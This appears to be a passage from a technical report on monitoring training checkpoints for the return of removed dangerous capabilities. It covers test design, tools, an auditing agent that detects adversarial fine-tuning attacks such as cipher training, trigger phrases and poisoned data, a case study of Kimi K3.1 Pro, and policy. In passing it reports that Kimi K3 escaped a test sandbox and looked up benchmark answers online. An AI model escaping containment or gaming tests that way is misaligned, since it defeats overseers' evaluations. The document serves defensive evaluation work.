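where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. This is zero if nothing has changed. At each checkpoint, he also measured how far the activations passed between layers had drifted from the base model and, in mixture-of-experts models, how evenly each layer spread tokens among its experts. He examined attention patterns and weight changes only occasionally. He compares runs only at the same training step, because a longer run has had more time to drift.

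Verma concludes that the direction of the drift, mostly whether activations grew or shrank relative to the base model, tracked capability better than the size of the drift did. The main evidence is two runs that used different methods to stop a mixture-of-experts model from sending most tokens to a few experts. Freezing the router made the activations shrink, and validation accuracy was 0.555. Adding small random noise to the router's input made them grow, and accuracy was 0.650. Verma calls the link between direction and capability correlational.

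The second run also shows that the sign of the drift is a poor warning by itself. Average drift was +0.026 at step 50, +0.059 at step 100 and −0.086 at step 125, while accuracy stayed high. Verma interprets the reversal as the model settling into a better state. But if both signs can accompany high capability, a developer needs a test score to interpret either one. These runs did not involve removed capabilities, so a monitor would need prompts on the target subject as well as neutral ones, and a measure of movement toward the original model.

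Internal measures can also understate a large change. In another of Verma's experiments, training all the weights of a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics cut its accuracy when reasoning before answering competition problems from 46% to 22%. But a measure of change in its attention heads was only about twice as high as in a model that had kept its ability.

For one search agent, a full validation pass took 68 minutes, about as long as 80 training steps. Verma recommends running such a pass every 500 to 1,000 steps, which would add 8% to 16% to training time, and warns that validating too often can add 40% to 70%. Saving checkpoints also slows training, and one save lengthened a step from about 735 seconds to 965. Verma's network storage wrote about 50 MB per second, so a 70 GB checkpoint would take about 23 minutes to save. He advises saving to a fast local disk first and copying the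 files afterward.

### Fewer questions per checkpoint

Several recent studies shorten tests with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability $\theta$ and each question a difficulty $b$ and a discrimination $a$, which says how sharply the question separates weaker from stronger models:

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}},\qquad I=a^2P(1-P).$$

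The information $I$ is highest for a discriminating question that the model has an even chance of getting right. An adaptive test estimates the model's ability after each answer, then selects the most informative remaining question.

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) tested an adaptive method of choosing questions on 61 to 94 pretraining checkpoints from each of six models. With 100 questions per benchmark, the score's total movement up and down over the run was about 30 times its net change under an earlier method for shortening tests, and about 6 times under the adaptive method. On MMLU, the adaptive method gave steadier and more valid results than randomly chosen questions while using one-fiftieth as many. The most informative questions changed from very easy to very hard as training progressed, so a fixed short test chosen for the starting checkpoint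 could become less useful later.

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) included the WMDP biology questions in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*. The ranking of models on 78 of the 1,273 questions correlated at 0.90 with the ranking from the full test when the questions were chosen adaptively, and at 0.86 when they were chosen at random. With 234 questions, the correlations were 0.92 for adaptive choice and 0.91 for random choice. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) is less encouraging, since neither of its two ways of choosing informative questions reliably beat random choice at any size tested.

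Ranking different models is also easier than detecting a small rise in one model. At 30% accuracy, the smallest rise that an ordinary score on 78 questions can detect is about 13 points, four times that of the full test. The shorter test would save about 0.03% of the run's compute, so shortening a multiple-choice test is not worth the lost sensitivity. The formula also ignores guessing, which accounts for most of the right answers from a model near chance.

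Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, come closer to monitoring. They fitted the method to 192 models and eight benchmarks, mostly on refusals and truthfulness, and found that about ten adaptive questions could replace several of the full tests. They also propose estimating a model's ability from 40 questions, comparing it with the model's earlier estimate, and flagging a shift only if it exceeds the smallest difference that 40 questions can detect.

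Shorter tests make more sense when each item is expensive. One pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, costs several hundred dollars, according to *EarlyEval* (2026). A version with images cost more than $2,200 for one model. *EarlyEval* reduces the cost by predicting partway through an attempt whether the agent will succeed, and stopping the attempt once the predicted outcome is likely enough. This preserved success rates and rankings for agents that weren't used to fit the predictor. A checkpoint that is regaining a skill may behave differently from those agents, so a developer should let a random sample of attempts run to the end.

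### Setting the interval

The earlier limit on the gap between tests, the tolerable climb divided by the rate of return, assumes a perfectly reliable alarm and an instant result. Real tests miss small rises, and training may continue while the developer waits. If $R$ is the largest tolerable rise, $d$ the smallest detectable one, $r$ the assumed rate of return and $D$ the delay in tokens, the gap $g$ must satisfy

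$$g\le\frac{R-d}{r}-D.$$

Suppose $R$ is 10 points, $d$ is 5 and the delay is 4 million tokens. In the run by Jin and colleagues, the RMU model's biology score rose by an average of 0.137 points per million tokens. Doubling that rate to allow for periods of faster increase gives a gap of about 14 million tokens, or 28 steps. For REX, the same calculation gives 56 million tokens. If the developer could tolerate only a 4-point rise, no gap would be short enough, because the test could not reliably detect a rise that small. The developer would need more test questions or a more sensitive signal.

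The alarm catches a five-point rise only 80% of the time. If it misses one, the next test comes 14 million tokens later, and the score could be up by about 14 points before the developer stops the run. If that is unacceptable, the developer should set $d$ to the rise that the test detects 95% of the time.

The assumed rate is the weakest part of the calculation. A developer can estimate it by fine-tuning a copy of the starting checkpoint on a sample of the new data and testing it every few steps. This pilot run should use the main run's highest learning rate. The gaps between checkpoints can vary. Billa, who trained models from scratch, saved checkpoints every 100 steps at first, then every 500, and finally every 2,000.

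### Tests in three tiers

For the RMU model, the developer could divide the tests as follows.

| Tier | When | Tests | Total compute, as a share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap signals | At the start and every 14 million tokens | Target and control questions, answer probabilities, a probe, CKA, a stand-in topic | 3% |
| Fuller tests | At the start, every 60 million tokens and after an alarm | 100 agent attempts, written answers, other languages and prompt formats | 10%, without alarms |
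| Relearning tests | At the start, at stage boundaries and before release | 10 million tokens of fine-tuning, with several seeds | 8% for two tests |

The total is about 21%, and nearly all of it comes from the two tiers that run least often. Experts would also need about 80 hours to mark the written answers, and their time may be harder to arrange than the compute. A developer with little expert time could have them mark only the answers from the starting checkpoint, any checkpoint that raises an alarm, and the release candidate.

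When a low-compute check triggers an alert, the developer should pause the run and retest the checkpoint with new questions. If the retest also shows a rise in the capability, a short relearning test on this checkpoint and the starting one can show whether the capability has also become easier to recover. The developer can then find where the rise began with a binary search over the saved checkpoints, which takes about four tests for 16 checkpoints.

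Developers should run a full relearning test at each boundary between training stages, because the data and learning rate both change there and the old estimate of how quickly the removed capability returns no longer applies. The test before release should use the exact model that users will receive, after any merging, compression or removal of experts.

A 50-billion-token run with the same 14-million-token gap would need about 3,500 quick tests. The tests would still use about 3% of the compute, but saving a 70 GB checkpoint for each would take 245 TB. The developer could instead run the tests on the weights already in memory and save only every fiftieth set, which would take about 5 TB. With fewer saved checkpoints, a rollback could lose more training, up to 700 million tokens in this case. Saved checkpoints also let a developer apply new tests to old runs. Verma went back through about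 14 TB of them and answered many questions without training anything new.

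## Published tools and what developers report

A developer can assemble most of a checkpoint monitor from free software. Existing programs score single models, compare two models or plot results, so the developer still has to write the code that raises an alarm based on a series of scores.

### Running the same test on every checkpoint

EleutherAI's *Language Model Evaluation Harness*, a program that runs standard tests on language models, can score a model partway through its training. The user names the model and a "revision", which is the model-sharing site Hugging Face's label for a particular checkpoint, such as step 100,000 of a Pythia model. The user can also point the harness to a local folder. It can read checkpoints saved by Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's software for training very large models, without converting them.

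Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2026) released version 0.4.12 of *lm-evaluation-harness* in May. A preview of version 0.5 makes it much easier to ask the same questions in several formats, because the user can switch a test between multiple choice, free text, step-by-step reasoning and cloze form, which scores each answer as a continuation of the question. Details of the new version may still change, so the developer should stay on one version for the whole run. The developer should also keep using the same software to run the model. EleutherAI warns that vLLM, a faster option, occasionally gives different outputs from the standard Hugging Face code, so a switch halfway through the series could look like a change in the model.

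The harness includes WMDP, and O'Brien and colleagues prepared two stricter versions of WMDP's biology questions. One is a subset of questions chosen because they are harder to answer using multiple-choice shortcuts, and the other is in cloze form.

Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, is better suited to tasks with many steps. It gives the model tools inside an isolated environment, repeats each task as often as the developer asks, and logs every attempt. The logs are worth reading because a model can raise its score by cheating. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, recalls that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, escaped a test sandbox and found a benchmark's answers online. A checkpoint that did this would appear to have regained the skill being tested.

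*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna et al., 2025) provides tools for the removal itself, with 13 unlearning algorithms and 16 evaluations covering the TOFU, WMDP and MUSE unlearning benchmarks. The code is free to reuse under the MIT licence, and the TOFU and MUSE projects now direct their users to it. The package also tests how faithful and robust each evaluation is.

The *OpenUnlearning* ranking of methods is a poor guide to which model will make a good starting checkpoint. The paper gives first place to SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, though it acknowledges limits in how it ranks methods. When Song and colleagues examined the released models with J-Access, 98% of the SimNPO models and 46% of the NPO models kept more internal access to the forgotten names than the clean reference did.

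### Tools for activations and for record-keeping

NeuroX, a Python library, extracts activations and ranks neurons. One of its methods is the formula that Lo and colleagues used to find place-name neurons. SAELens and sparsify train and load sparse autoencoders. The diffing-toolkit, from a research project on fine-tuning, compares a base model with a fine-tuned one using crosscoders and several other methods.

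The evaluation harness can use features from SAELens or sparsify to steer a model by adding a chosen direction to its activations while it answers. A developer could strengthen a feature for the target subject in each checkpoint and see whether the answers improve. Song and colleagues cite earlier work that recovered supposedly forgotten knowledge by steering. If the same amount of steering produced more correct answers at each new checkpoint, the suppression would probably be weakening. Nobody appears to have tried this on a series of checkpoints.

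Experiment trackers such as Weights & Biases and MLflow store the scores, plot them against the training step and keep the settings of each run. Some can send an alert when a score crosses a fixed threshold. The developer has to choose that threshold, taking into account the number of questions and checkpoints.

No published program appears to track a removed capability from the starting checkpoint to release. TamperTest scores a model repeatedly, but only during a simulated attack on a finished model, and CANARY compares only two models at a time. The developer would have to write software that scores the original model and the clean reference alongside each checkpoint, converts the results to a common scale, and adds up the evidence over the run. When an alarm goes off, the software would also have to start the same relearning tests on the suspect checkpoint and the starting one.

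Most of this is simple code. Deciding when the alarm should trigger is harder, because the developer needs some training runs in which the capability is known to have returned and some in which it is known not to have returned.

### Public models to practise on

The table shows which of the necessary models three public collections supply.

| Collection | Original model | Starting checkpoint | Clean reference | Checkpoints from later training |
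|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Yes, but nobody removed anything | No | No | No, only from pretraining |
| OpenUnlearning's TOFU models | Yes | Yes, several hundred | Yes | No |
| Deep Ignorance | Yes, unfiltered | Yes, filtered or with circuit breaking | Approximately, the filtered models | Before and after the final phase only |

Pythia has the longest series of checkpoints. EleutherAI published 154 for each model, at step 0, at powers of two from 1 to 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. At about two million tokens per step, the later checkpoints are 2.1 billion tokens apart, roughly 150 times the 14-million-token gap calculated for an RMU model. The checkpoints are useful for measuring how much probes, CKA and test scores vary during ordinary training, but they can't be used to test whether a monitor would catch the return of a removed capability.

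Each OpenUnlearning model is the final checkpoint of a different unlearning run, with its own method and settings, so the developer has to do the later training. The models are small enough to make this practical, and the clean reference can go through the same training. But their forgotten facts come from fine-tuning, not pretraining.

The Deep Ignorance models fill that gap. O'Brien and colleagues gave them the same architecture as Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model, so a developer can reuse code written for one on the other. The suite includes models trained on filtered data, models with circuit breaking, and models with both, and the two training mixtures are public. A developer could use the unfiltered model as the original, the same model with circuit breaking as the starting checkpoint, and a filtered model as the clean reference. The filtered model is an imperfect reference because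 the filter missed some hazardous text and removed some harmless biology.

Two of the models can be used to test a monitor for false alarms. They had identical filtered pretraining but differed in the final training phase, the last 50 billion tokens, where the strong filter removed 9.36% of the documents from one model's data and the weak filter removed 4.96% from the other's. The weakly filtered model was therefore also trained on documents that contained flagged terms but that a classifier had passed. If a monitor raised an alarm only for that model, it might be reacting to harmless biology, or the classifier might have let through harmful material.

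To produce a rise on purpose, a developer could take a filtered model saved before the final phase and train it on the unfiltered mixture, saving checkpoints as often as needed. By the usual approximation, the full phase would take

$$6\times(6.9\times10^{9})\times(5\times10^{10})=2.1\times10^{21}$$

operations, or about 1,400 hours on one H100 processor running at 40% of its top speed. This would test the detection of new learning. To test the detection of resurfacing knowledge, the developer could fine-tune the circuit-breaking model on unrelated text, which needs much less compute.

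The range of scores is narrow in either case. O'Brien and colleagues stopped improving the unfiltered model once it reached about 50% on the WMDP biology questions, so it scores at most 25 points above guessing. They also did not instruction-tune the models, which makes them awkward to use for written answers or agent tasks.

### An agent that audits fine-tuning

A related problem is that customers can use a company's fine-tuning service to undo a model's safety training, sometimes with data in which every example looks harmless. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to check for this.

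The auditor can read the training data, question the model from before and after fine-tuning, run a test of 330 harmful requests, and write short programs. It chooses which tools to use and for how long, then gives the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10. An alarm goes off if the score reaches a chosen threshold.

In one audit, the training data taught a model to converse in a cipher. The auditor worked out the cipher from three examples and used it to ask the original and fine-tuned models a question about making a bomb. The original model was confused, while the fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer in the cipher. The standard test in plain English would have missed this. The auditor also found several of the other attacks only by asking questions in the same form as the training data.

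Egler and colleagues tested the auditor on eight attacks and five harmless fine-tunes, running 20 separate audits of each. The attacks included a hidden trigger phrase, a dataset with 1% harmful examples, and lists of numbers written by a misaligned model. The table shows the share of audits of harmful fine-tunes that set off the alarm when the threshold was set for each of three false-alarm rates.

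| Tools available to the auditor | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard harmful-request test | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data, questions, and a test adapted to the attack | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus summaries of the whole dataset | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
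| The same, plus Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The headline result is 56.2% detection at a 1% false-alarm rate, but only 100 audits were of harmless models, so 1% is a single audit. Allowing no false alarms cuts detection with the same tools to 6.2%, so the headline figure depends heavily on how the auditor scored one or two harmless cases. Results at a 5% false-alarm rate are steadier, and the three fullest sets of tools all detect between 57% and 61%. The harmless audits also cover only five datasets, and the false-alarm rate could be quite different on others.

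For a removed capability, the larger difficulty is how Egler and colleagues define a harmless fine-tune. They attribute some of the errors to real weaknesses that the auditor found in models fine-tuned on innocent data, but they count these as false alarms because the customer meant no harm. By this definition, a capability that returns during ordinary training would also be a false alarm, even though it is what the developer wants to catch.

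The published code could still be a good starting point. A developer could supply the starting checkpoint as the earlier model and the latest checkpoint as the later one, replace the harmful requests with questions on the target subject, and ask for a score based on whether the capability rose. It would help that the auditor tends to borrow question forms from the training data, since unrelated data sometimes bring knowledge back when they share a sentence form with it. The developer would need to measure the detection rate again, because none of the eight attacks involved knowledge that had been removed.

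### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot AI weakened a dangerous skill in a model whose weights it was about to publish, and reported test scores with and without the change. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, mostly reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of tasks.

According to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot measured the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws as training increased and found that it rose steadily, although nobody had set out to teach the model hacking. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the midtraining data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both from the version it planned to release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

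In an article for the Russian security news site SecurityLab, Antipov (2026) describes the company's internal test, xdev-bench-hard. Its tasks reproduce real flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, Node.js and the Exim mail server. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and must write an attack that runs code of its choosing in a sandbox and retrieves a hidden string. It has three attempts, with no strict limit on time or the length of its output.

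The last column of the table is a calculation from the published scores.

| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if the test has 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security material left in | 90.5% | 19 |

All four scores correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 21, so the test very likely has 21 tasks or a multiple of 21. If it has 21, the model solved two fewer tasks after the removal. If the two versions were equally able and got different results on only two tasks, the released version would do worse on both a quarter of the time, so the scores are weak evidence that the removal had any effect. The ten-task gain over Kimi K3 is much too large to be due to chance.

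Even without the security material, the released model scored 48 points higher than its predecessor. Antipov reports Moonshot's explanation that better programming, better bug-finding and longer chains of action improve hacking too. More training on ordinary code could therefore raise the exploit score again without bringing back anything that was removed. Monitoring would need general coding tests as controls, and even those might not distinguish better coding from the return of a removed capability, because the skills overlap so much.

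The test would also be a poor monitor for the released model. The model starts at 81% on 21 tasks, so its score can rise by at most 19 points, but a rise would have to be about 21 points for an alarm at the 5% significance level to catch it four times in five. Reliably catching a 9.5-point rise, which would return the model to the unfiltered version's score, would take about 105 tasks.

Moonshot tried to reduce the skill rather than remove it altogether. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company aimed to avoid publishing weights that would push the limits of hacking ability. It argues that an open model helps more organisations find flaws in their own software, including old systems that nobody checks. Maier credits Moonshot for publishing the comparison, which developers rarely do, but points out that 81% is a high score for a model that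 anyone can download. Constantin's figure for DeepSeek's open model lends Moonshot some support, since outsiders looking for a hacking tool could already download one that scored at least as well.

Moonshot AI released the weights on November 4, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), and they can be downloaded from the company's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face. Shortly before the release, Antipov wrote that nobody knew how hard it would be to restore the capabilities Moonshot had weakened, and that the company had provided no independent evidence that the weakening would last. Since then, no one appears to have published measurements of the model's hacking ability after further fine-tuning.

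Part of the reason is the model's size. It has 2.8 trillion weights and uses about 104 billion of them for each token. A relearning test on 10 million tokens would need about $6.2\times10^{18}$ operations, which one H100 could do in only about four hours. But at one byte per weight, holding the model in memory takes 35 H100s, and training it takes more. Outsiders also don't have the version with the security material left in, so they can compare their results only with that version's published score.

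An independent test of Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, could provide another comparison. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that Kimi K3 got an average of 17 steps into a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts. Counting steps gives partial credit, so a tester running the same attack before and after fine-tuning Kimi K3.1 Pro might see a change that a pass-or-fail score would miss.

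### What the rules ask for

Published rules on testing mostly concern dangerous capabilities in general. The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary code for showing compliance with the AI Act, applies to the most capable models. Developers who follow it must run lighter evaluations at trigger points throughout a model's life, which they can define by training compute, time or stage of development. They must also update their report on a model if further post-training materially changes its capabilities. Checkpoint tests for a removed capability would fit under both provisions, but neither requires them.

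The code's provisions on safeguards are more relevant to removed capabilities. They list filtering the training data as one possible measure and call for safeguards that can withstand attacks such as fine-tuning. This gives a developer who relies on filtering or unlearning a reason to run relearning tests before release. The code does not specifically mention that the developer's own later training could undo the removal.

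Most modifications made by someone other than a general-purpose model's original developer fall below the EU's threshold for treating that person as the model's new provider. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally set this threshold at a third of the compute used to train the original model. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack used 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the number their models had already been trained on.

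Developers' frameworks have used similarly wide intervals. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for an evaluation with every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements. Both companies have since revised their policies. Such intervals suit general capabilities that grow with scale, but a suppressed capability can return within an afternoon of fine-tuning.

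In practice, developers sometimes test more often than that. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) describes evaluations of several snapshots from training, including versions trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. O'Brien and colleagues quote Google's warning, in a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, that revisions over the next few months could reach a critical level of capability. These statements are about a model becoming more dangerous than any before it.

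The usual thresholds are absolute. A model passes if it cannot give someone more than a certain amount of help with a weapon. If the original model was already below the threshold, a removed capability could return in full without the model crossing it. If the removal brought the model below the threshold, waiting for the model to cross it again would leave no time to respond. The developer would need a lower alarm level, based on the starting checkpoint's score.
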